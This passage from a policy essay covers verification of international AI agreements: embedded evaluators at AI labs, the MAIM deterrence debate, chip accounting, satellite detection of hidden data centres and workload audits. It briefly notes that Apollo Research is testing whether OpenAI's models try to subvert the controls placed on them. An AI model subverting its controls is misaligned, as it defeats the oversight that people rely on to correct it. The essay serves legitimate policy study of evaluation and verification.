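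In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of the case. That may satisfy the public, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would want to see the evidence that Anthropic has the most reason to hide from it.

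OpenAI's arrangements, announced in November, are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, so readers can judge how far to trust a clean result. Such a result may be weak evidence, because the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Transluce has only six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

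OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot was much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise but welcomed it because nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything.

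Gyges is harsher about Anthropic, arguing that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the company and holds only powers that Anthropic can revoke. METR itself discloses the social ties. Anthropic's ability to revoke METR's powers matters most for verification, because a state or company planning to cheat could ask the inspectors to leave. Their removal would serve as a warning only if somebody else was ready to act on it.

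### Why rivals don't yet inspect each other

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to a small version of mutual inspection, in which they would have stress-tested each other's public models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*). The contract would have been legally binding, according to *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Each company would have accessed the other's commercial models through the same kind of software connection that customers use, and promised not to keep the other's data. Without access to unreleased models, neither company would have learned what the other was training.

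Trade secrets are an obvious obstacle, and competition law may be another. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Exchanging test results is very different from agreeing to slow down, but companies would have reason to worry about the legal risk of both.

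The companies may find a shared body easier to accept. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three had discussed creating one. Such a body would be the corporate counterpart of Daley's secretariat and would also need someone willing to punish a member.

Even very good inspectors inside American companies would do nothing to solve the international problem. As Wagman points out, they can't tell the US government what China is doing, and China has little reason to believe an American nonprofit's report on an American company. To trust inspections of American companies, China would need inspectors of its own, or at least a say in choosing them.

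### Would a successful regime be a singleton?

If every state with advanced AI joined a mutual verification regime and kept its rules, Bostrom might say that they had built a singleton after all. He defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. But he uses "agency" broadly enough to include a moral code that enforces itself. People who follow the code treat one another better than they treat outsiders, and once enough people have joined and can monitor compliance, everyone else gains by joining too. If the code coordinated the behaviour of the whole world, it would count as a singleton even with nobody in charge.

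A fully successful regime could look much like a single global authority. Members would share access to chips and deny it to outsiders, as in the MIRI draft, and they would be worse off if they left. The regime would probably still not meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, because it would cover only AI and would not set taxes or borders. But if AI did most of the work in the world, control over AI might come close to control over everything else.

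Whether an arrangement counts as a singleton doesn't settle much, since Bostrom himself says that a singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals. It is more useful to compare what someone could do after taking over each institution. Someone who took over an authority on the 1946 model would hold the world's most advanced AI and the right to stop anyone else from building it. Someone who took over Daley's secretariat could leak secrets and issue false reports, but would have no AI of their own, and both governments could compare the reports with their own intelligence. Misusing the MIRI coalition would require control of both Washington and Beijing, though if those two colluded, the rest of the world would have little protection. A self-enforcing code would have no central institution to take over.

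The dispute is largely about concentrated control, and mutual verification has the better case there. It does less to address Hanson's fear that everyone will make the same mistake at once. If every state enforces the same bad rule, the harm is as widespread as if a world government had imposed it, and the rule may be harder to correct with nobody in charge. Divided control is also slower. The vetoes that would stop either government from abusing the MIRI coalition would also let either delay an inspection, while a declared data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours.

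Monitoring with AI could also concentrate control without any change to the treaty. Another of Bostrom's examples of a singleton is a superintelligent machine that stays in the background and enforces only a few basic conditions, such as security. If both states relied on one monitoring system, whoever could alter its software would control the regime. Rivals who wanted to keep power divided would each have to build and run their own system.

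## The case for relying on national strength and deterrence

A world authority and a mutual inspection regime would both require a great power to accept limits on a vital technology and count on other states to keep to them. Some strategists think no government should count on that when its survival may be at stake. They argue that it should rely on its own strength instead, but they disagree about what that requires, and some of their recommendations conflict.

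### The sceptics' view of arms control

The strategist Colin Gray made the best-known case against arms control in *House of Cards* (1992), whose subtitle is *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He argued that hostile states have the greatest need for limits on their weapons, but their hostility makes them unwilling to give up any weapon that might help them win. Once relations improve, they can easily agree on limits, but by then the limits no longer matter much.

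In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a paper for the American think tank the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge (2026) extends Gray's argument to how democracies behave after signing a treaty. Leaders become invested in the treaty, and no government wants to tell voters that they are less safe. Officials therefore play down signs of cheating, and anyone who presses the issue risks being called an enemy of peace. The democracy itself keeps complying, sometimes without any legal duty. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, for example, but the United States has observed its terms and, in Dodge's view, has lost much of its skill in developing warheads. Dodge argues that authoritarian states have broken inconvenient treaties for a century and rarely faced serious consequences.

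If Dodge is right, better monitoring would not be enough. A state has little to lose from being caught when its rivals prefer to ignore violations, so even near-certain detection might not deter it. Dodge wants a "red team" of critics to advise every American negotiation, and wants Congress to demand a list of likely violations beforehand, with a concrete consequence for each. Dodge thinks that without such corrections, the United States would be safer with no arms control.

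Gray's paradox is most convincing for a weapon that could decide the whole contest, which is how some officials see AI, but it is less convincing as a general law. As Schelling and Halperin argued, enemies can share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would hurt both. Gray thought that any agreement hostile states could reach would be unimportant, but one that kept two governments from losing control of their AI would matter a great deal. Dodge treats the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 as evidence that leaving a treaty can do no harm, since Washington and Moscow went on to agree to cut their offensive forces. A Chinese planner might conclude from the same withdrawal that American commitments last only as long as Washington finds them useful.

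Other sceptics base their case on the technology itself. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs visible infrastructure, whereas military and civilian AI are often the same, so inspectors who could tell them apart would also see military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance by requiring distinct hardware. That might help with weapons, but it would do less about a general-purpose model that is dangerous whoever trains it.

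### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that distrusts treaties can still deter rivals with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatened to give the rival lasting dominance, or if the rival risked losing control of a system that endangered everyone. If every state expects sabotage, none has much reason to attempt such a project. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

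The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. But MAIM works by pre-emption, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. The threatened state disables a rival's AI project before it succeeds, so the state doesn't need forces that could survive a first strike. The prospect of sabotage can also deter when nobody could prove who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

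They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. A state that started one with a lead of a few months might end up far ahead, or with a system it could not control. Its rivals would respond by escalating from covert interference in training runs to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres. To make this less dangerous, the strategy calls for states to discuss their red lines in advance, build data centres away from cities and avoid protecting them so heavily that only a major attack could disable them.

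### What the threat requires

A state making this threat has to be able to see the rival's project, which is easier now than it may be later. Leading developers train their models on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. But chips and buildings are only inputs, and Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that better algorithms, model designs or uses of data could matter just as much. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. American analysts might mistake a stockpile of chips for an attempt to build superintelligence when China was only preparing a national cloud service, or they might miss a new kind of model altogether.

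Judging when a visible project has become dangerous is harder. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the strategy against seven conditions for successful deterrence and treats the lack of clear red lines that a rival can monitor as the strategy's main flaw. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, whatever its developer intended. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will do, and they can extend its abilities after training. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state could also advance in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

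Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a large fleet of AI systems doing research by itself would be a recognisable line, and that most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has brought down the US power grid. The comparison isn't very close, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas automation increases gradually. METR had to put staff inside Anthropic to assess how far AI was speeding up the company's research. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement from outside while the company tried to keep it out.

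A state that relies on deterrence must also be able to disable a rival's AI project. Developers watch training closely, so they would probably notice interference and could restart from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. Missiles would do more damage, but in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats a judgement he reached with colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

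Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even when it only slows a rival. The rival must spend money on protection and may choose safer methods of development, and if it refuses all talks, other states learn something about its intentions. This is reasonable, but it gives up much of the claim that sabotage was "assured" to stop a rival. A six-month delay helps only if someone uses the time to make AI safer or to negotiate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is otherwise sympathetic to deterrence, similarly finds it implausible that threats could halt progress permanently.

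Dispersing or hardening projects would weaken the threat further. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a determined state could move training underground or spread it over many sites. If it also became very good at resisting cyberattacks, the only remaining threat would be missile strikes, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* considers dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect hardening to cost a state time that it needs for the race, and would treat hardening combined with a refusal to negotiate as a warning. But a state that only feared sabotage would also harden its projects, and its rivals could easily misread this.

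### How the threat could start a war

The United States said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney infer that China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case its threat of sabotage would not be credible. Hendrycks and Khoja blame the danger on the race itself. They argue that without an agreed way to escalate gradually, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might go straight to preventive war.

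A simple model shows why both sides have a point. Let *r* be the chance that a rival is about to gain dominance, *s* the chance that an attack would stop it, *D* the loss if it succeeds and *W* the expected cost of attacking, including the risk of war. Leaving aside the option of waiting for better evidence, attacking is worthwhile when

*r* × *s* × *D* > *W*, or *r* > *W* ÷ (*s* × *D*).

If *D* is no larger than *W*, an attack is never worthwhile and the threat is empty. If *D* is twenty times *W*, an attack that is sure to work is worthwhile once *r* passes 5%, and one with an even chance of working once *r* passes 10%. Leaders who think the stakes are enormous would therefore act on very thin evidence. Mazarr and his colleagues feared a similar outcome, a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

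Much then depends on how bad it would be to lose the race. James Fearon, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks a nuclear-armed state would lose less than many people assume. To disarm it, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons all at once, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely than a successful disarming strike, because a state could smuggle bombs in or deliver them by undersea drone. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might overcome all these obstacles. Neither claim can be tested in advance, and Karl Mueller argues in the same collection as Fearon that leaders' beliefs will affect stability more than the facts.

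Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* roughly estimates how likely MAIM is to slow AI, assuming the United States is in the lead. Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China would expect a United States with superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power, a 60% chance that China would then carry out attacks serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that MAIM would slow AI for a while. The estimates are one person's guesses, and they don't cover whether the standoff would then last for years.

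Some of MAIM's critics would rather make attacks useless than threaten them. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, while each watches the other closely, keeps pace and protects its own infrastructure. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience over winning the race or slowing it. According to another RAND analysis, a country that lost the sprint to advanced AI could, in some scenarios, still pull ahead later because it coped better with the disruption. These ideas suit the gradual transition that Mazarr expects. They would help much less if a rival lost control of a very powerful system, since no country could be sure of withstanding the consequences.

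### Why deterrence needs inspection

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to enforce a limit it can't monitor, and it can't monitor the limit without the inspections. It could instead threaten something easier to see, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, but that would be closer to blackmail than deterrence.

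The model above shows what inspection could add. Suppose a state puts the chance that its rival is close to dominance at 10%, and would attack at anything above 5%. It then receives an inspection report. Say that inspectors would clear an innocent project 95% of the time and would wrongly clear a dangerous one 20% of the time. After a clean report, the chance of danger is

(10% × 20%) ÷ (10% × 20% + 90% × 95%) ≈ 2.3%,

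and the state has no reason to attack. After a bad report the chance rises to 64%. The numbers are invented, but they show that even rather leaky inspection could prevent a war by reassuring a frightened government. It would also tell that government exactly where to aim, which is one reason the rival might refuse it.

Supporters of MAIM largely accept this. Hendrycks and Khoja write that its minimal forms need no new treaty, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement, and they present deterrence as a way to make wary states want both. Delaney also thinks a lasting standoff would depend on verification, because a state that can't tell whether its rival is complying has a reason to break out first. MIRI would set the red line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where monitoring is easier. Its draft treaty covers much the same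 ground and also lets members use sabotage as a last resort. With these changes, the two positions differ mainly over whether rivals should write the rule down and agree on who checks it.

### Relying on a lead

The other way to avoid depending on an agreement is to stay so far ahead that none is needed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report otherwise devoted to verification, Scher and Thiergart (2024) allow that this could work for the United States, "at least in the short term". If it kept its lead through strict export controls on AI chips and very strong security around its models' weights, it could govern the most advanced AI by domestic law without fear that others were building the same thing abroad.

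How long a lead lasts depends partly on algorithmic efficiency. Suppose export controls hold a rival to a ninth of the leader's compute, while the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If the rival learns of the same improvements, it can match today's best model in two years without any more chips. The leader will have a better model by then, but if today's model is already dangerous, both countries will have a dangerous model. Theft could be even faster. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States in the years up to 2025, and thought it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

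A lead is still worth having because it lets a government slow down for safety without immediately falling behind. But a government that races to extend its lead takes on much of the risk that the lead could have helped it avoid.

Protecting a lead also conflicts with MAIM. A state that wants to stay ahead should lock up its weights, harden its data centres and threaten severe retaliation against saboteurs. Wildeford and Delaney describe this course as the alternative to accepting MAIM. For mutual deterrence, a state should instead leave its projects visible and open to attack. According to Delaney, that could even mean forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity, which would also make the models easier for terrorists or criminals to steal.

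A lead big enough to make agreements unnecessary would probably also frighten the country left behind. Delaney suggests that the United States could try to reassure China by building its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create a new AI without that safeguard. The United States might not want to accept these limits. If it did, China would still need a way to check that the models used by American forces had the safeguard.

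## What must be detected, and whether hidden projects can be found

Sabotage, sanctions and treaties do not work against a project nobody has found. A state could break a limit on AI development in at least six ways, and the evidence for each is quite different.

| Violation | What might reveal it |
|---|---|
| Running an undeclared data centre | Construction, heat, power use, missing chips, staff who talk |
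| Doing forbidden work in a declared data centre | Records and measurements from inside the site |
| Diverting chips | Gaps between sales, shipping and installation records |
| Making advanced chips in secret | Factory construction, purchases of specialised machines |
| Copying or stealing a finished model | Security logs, informants, later use of the model on a large scale |
| Carrying out restricted research | Informants, changes in where researchers work |

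Diverted or secretly made chips are useless until someone installs them, most likely in an undeclared data centre. A stolen model is harder to trace because it is easy to copy. Scher and Thiergart would focus on preventing the theft, with security strong enough to keep the weights inside one data centre and close monitoring of that site. Restricted research may need only a few people and modest computing power, so inspectors would depend heavily on someone reporting it.

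### The weakest part

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reduces the detection of large-scale violations to four questions. Did the declared computations happen as described? Did those computations follow the rules? Did the declared data centres run any other computations? Are there undeclared data centres? If a regime can answer all four satisfactorily, it can rule out violations on the scale the paper considers, which is thousands of chips used for several months.

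A state that wants to cheat has to defeat only one of these checks and will choose the one least likely to catch it. The regime's chance of detecting a violation is therefore roughly that of its weakest check. Suppose the first three checks would each catch a violation 90% of the time and the search for undeclared data centres would succeed 40% of the time. The regime would then have about a 40% chance of detecting a violation, and better equipment inside the declared sites wouldn't improve that figure.

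Baker and colleagues caution that the least visible route may be too expensive or slow to use. For example, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) say in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that an undersea data centre could be very hard to detect once it was running, but so difficult to build and maintain that a cheat would probably prefer a site on land. Baker and colleagues also note that a cheat could combine small violations, using some unaccounted-for time in declared data centres and a small hidden site. They suggest leaving a margin for this, for instance by having each check look for violations half the size of the one that matters.

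*How to Catch a GPU* predicts that the search for hidden sites will fail first as dangerous AI needs less compute. Inspectors inside a known data centre can, in the worst case, have its power cut off, but they can't do that to a site they haven't found.

### Following the chips

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced ones. Only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and shipping to a declared data centre. They would then use cameras or repeat visits to check that it stayed there. Owners would have to declare chips already in use, and inspectors would compare the declarations with sales records.

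Scher and Thiergart think this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites. They also consider chips that report their location by timing signals to and from servers in known places. These chips would spare their owner some inspections, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its position.

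Outsiders can already do some of the accounting. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates who holds the world's AI computing power, and *How to Catch a GPU* used its data to match 15.7 million of 20.2 million "chips" to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners, whom Epoch AI groups together. The other 3.4 million belong to a mix of owners that Epoch AI says includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses and laboratories.

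According to *How to Catch a GPU*, investigators could probably trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, so a million would need about 1,300 megawatts, more than a typical large nuclear reactor produces. A million H100s could perform the 10²⁶ operations in the opening example in three days.

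That limit is not very reliable. Epoch AI infers ownership largely from sales revenue, company reports and analysts' estimates, and doesn't establish which country the chips are in or who uses them. In April 2026 it corrected an error that had inflated the "Other" category by about a million H100-equivalents, as much as the limit itself (Epoch AI, 2026). A company whose purchases are public can also hide some of its chips, especially with its government's help.

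This last possibility would give Chinese analysts at least as much to worry about as American ones. Five American companies own about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. If they hid 1% of their share of the 20.2 million, they would have about 135,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a very large secret project.

The total is also growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. An inspectorate that lost track of 1% of those chips would be missing the equivalent of 20,000 H100s after three months.

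Secret production is a smaller worry for now. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that a factory able to make frontier chips is too large and complex to build in secret. But a Reuters report, summarised in OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, described a prototype of an advanced chip-making machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's work. The prototype is still being tested, so it isn't supplying chips to any data centres yet.

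### The evidence from smuggling

American export controls have tested chip accounting in practice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two lines of evidence. One starts with indictments and press reports about chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and gives a median of 530,000. The other starts with the number of sellers in China and how much each trades, and gives 700,000. The two roughly agree, which is reassuring, though some reports contribute to both.

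Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The largest, an American indictment over servers made by Supermicro, may account for about 141,000, more than the 100,000-chip site in the opening example. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI had to assume what share of diverted chips investigators and journalists notice. It chose a median of 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. So the report is good evidence that large diversions occur, but it doesn't show what share of them inspectors would catch under a treaty.

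Comparing records can sometimes reveal that chips are missing. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own count of equipment at its sites came to about 86,000. In a verification regime, that gap of about 50,000 would be an excellent reason to send inspectors, though it doesn't prove that the processors went to China. Customs records can reveal similar gaps. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports.

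Both comparisons depend on totals of past shipments, so a discrepancy that takes a year to appear would come too late to stop a training run that takes a month.

A treaty regime should do better than the export controls, because it could require owners to account for every chip after the sale. But it would also face a more capable opponent, since a government can protect its suppliers and alter its own records. The smuggled chips might be less of a problem than they look, because although they are hidden from the US government, trading in them isn't illegal in China, and the Chinese government could declare them if it joined an agreement.

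The forecasters of the AI Futures Project are more optimistic. Plan A is their scenario for a verified deal between the United States and China, and they estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox similarly estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare. The AI Futures Project also estimates that if China began a competent effort a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, according to figures a reader quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*.

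These small percentages of a 20.2 million total come to between 20,000 and 280,000 H100-equivalents. Gathered in one place, 20,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five months, and 280,000 could do so in ten days. The project's members disagreed about covert projects while writing the plan and remain quite uncertain.

### Satellites

If chips go missing, the difficulty of finding them depends heavily on the size of the site that holds them. The table gives estimates from *How to Catch a GPU* for sites whose owners don't try to hide them. Power is calculated from the 130-megawatt figure, assuming an average American home uses 1.2 kilowatts.

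| H100-equivalents | Power | Homes using the same power | How easy it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | 110,000 | Satellites find it reliably |
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | 11,000 | Mostly detectable, chiefly from its cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts | 1,100 | Hard to tell from a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.13 megawatts | 110 | Fits in a 12-metre container and shows nothing unusual |

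A building with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it usually has cooling towers or large chillers that would look odd on a building of that size. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment is the kind that many offices and hotels have.

The evidence for a floor near 10,000 is fairly thin and comes mainly from one image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than searching a country for one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes ordinary satellite photographs as poorly suited to finding sites from scratch but very good for following construction. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images as a supplement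 to stronger methods.

Images are very useful once analysts know where to look. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but a satellite photograph from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI had permits for 15 gas turbines at its Colossus data centre, and photographs from an aeroplane showed 35. The company removed the extra ones after public complaints. This was verification on a small scale, with a declared number, an outside check and a correction. A rival state would probably not allow such a flight, but analysts can also count turbines in satellite images.

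Estimating how much computing a site can do is less exact. Analysts used Colossus's cooling equipment to estimate its power at between 200 and 500 megawatts, while the published figure is 300. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, that range is equivalent to about 150,000 to 380,000 H100s, so the owner could add 100,000 without analysts being able to tell from the estimate. Distance is less of an obstacle to such estimates. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest.

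Infrared images are often much coarser. Those from the Landsat-8 satellite have a resolution of 100 metres, as Teague and colleagues note, so a 2,000-square-metre building would cover a fifth of one pixel. Clouds also often block the view. A newer commercial satellite, HotSat-2, has a resolution of 3.5 metres, which should be enough to pick out a hot roof, but an analyst could not tell from the image whether the heat came from AI chips or a factory.

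*How to Catch a GPU* notes that Epoch AI's public catalogue, which focuses on very large sites, has located only about 15% of the compute in its count. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant total. Intelligence agencies can presumably do much better, though how much is not public.

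### Power and people

Electricity records offer a separate clue, because a data centre draws much the same power day and night while most commercial buildings don't. But many innocent sites also draw steady power. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and the number above 0.1 megawatts at between 10,000 and 30,000. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines can look similar. Inspectors would also need the rival's electricity companies to cooperate, and a site that generates its own power won't appear in their records, though its generators may be visible from above, as they were in Memphis.

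Human sources can reveal things no sensor can, including a project's purpose. Large training runs need frequent attention from technicians. When Meta trained a version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, according to Teague and colleagues. A secret site of that size would need technicians nearby, as well as builders, suppliers and managers.

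Suppose 200 people know enough to expose the project, and each has a 1% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

With 20 people it falls to 18%. A government could improve its odds further by choosing loyal staff, telling most of them very little and threatening anyone who talks. Baker and colleagues therefore say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes would work, although states could set them up quickly and use them to detect any kind of violation. Baker and colleagues also suggest that inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies. A state can spy without its rival's permission, but other countries may have trouble checking what its spy agency tells them.

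### Combining the evidence

Each of these methods is unreliable alone, so the case for verification depends on using several together. The table shows invented probabilities that each kind of evidence would expose a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents before a ten-month training run ended. It gives figures for an owner who is careless about secrecy, a careful owner, and the average of the two.

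| Evidence | Average | Careless owner | Careful owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Power records | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Chip and supplier records | 40% | 65% | 15% |
| Informants and spies | 40% | 65% | 15% |

If the four were independent, the average chances would give

1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 87%.

That would deter many governments. But an owner who is careful about satellites will probably be careful about staff and paperwork too, so the methods tend to fail together. The same calculation gives a 99% chance of detection for a careless owner and only 48% for a careful one. If the two kinds of owner are equally common, the overall chance is 73%. A state that has decided to break a treaty over its most important technology is much more likely to be careful, so 48% is the figure to plan around.

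False alarms also make detection harder. If there are 10,000 innocent industrial sites and each method wrongly flags 5% of them, inspectors who follow up every site flagged by any method would have to look into about 1,850. If they wait until two methods flag the same site, the number drops to about 140, but the chance of catching the real site falls from 87% to 53%, even assuming, optimistically, that the methods are independent. The number of innocent sites a country would let its rival visit may therefore matter as much as the quality of the sensors.

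### The detection floor today

The smallest site that can be detected has about 10,000 H100-equivalents, assuming its owner doesn't try to hide it. Nobody has established a minimum for sites that are deliberately hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a determined state might conceal a site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it judges that hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

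Whether that is good enough depends on where the agreement sets its compute limit. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations, a site with just under 10,000 H100-equivalents would need more than 290 days to reach it, which gives informants and auditors a fair amount of time. The MIRI draft's ban starts at 10²⁴, and a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, which satellites could easily miss, would reach that limit in 29 days. An agreement that strict would have to rely almost entirely on chip accounting and human sources.

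How much a hidden project matters also depends on what the other parties fear. Rodriguez and Cox report the argument that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with projects in the open. This is convincing if the other parties fear that a cheat will overtake everyone else, since a regime that tracks all new chips would leave the cheat with an ageing stock. It is much less reassuring if some capability is dangerous in anyone's hands, because the hidden project then only has to reach that capability.

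## How work inside declared data centres could be checked

Besides finding every data centre, inspectors have to learn what the chips in declared ones computed, because the fast route to breakout is through a declared site.

The main proposal, workload verification, is similar to a tax audit. The operator commits to a record of its computations, inspectors pick parts of the record, and machines that both sides trust rerun the computations in those parts to check whether the results match the record.

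### Shavit's scheme

The idea of using such audits to enforce rules between states comes largely from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which built on earlier research into how developers could prove that they had trained a model themselves.

During training, the operator would save a transcript containing the settings, the data in the order the model processed them, and copies of the weights at regular intervals. The inspectors would get only hashes of the transcript. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash, so an operator that has handed over the hashes can't later pass off an altered transcript as the original.

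The transcript still needs a link to the actual chips. Shavit proposed that each chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it, should briefly pause the chip at random moments, hash the part of the model in its memory and store the hash where the operator couldn't alter it. The moments would be random because an operator that knew the timing could swap in harmless weights beforehand. Different training runs almost never produce the same weights, so each stored hash identifies one run.

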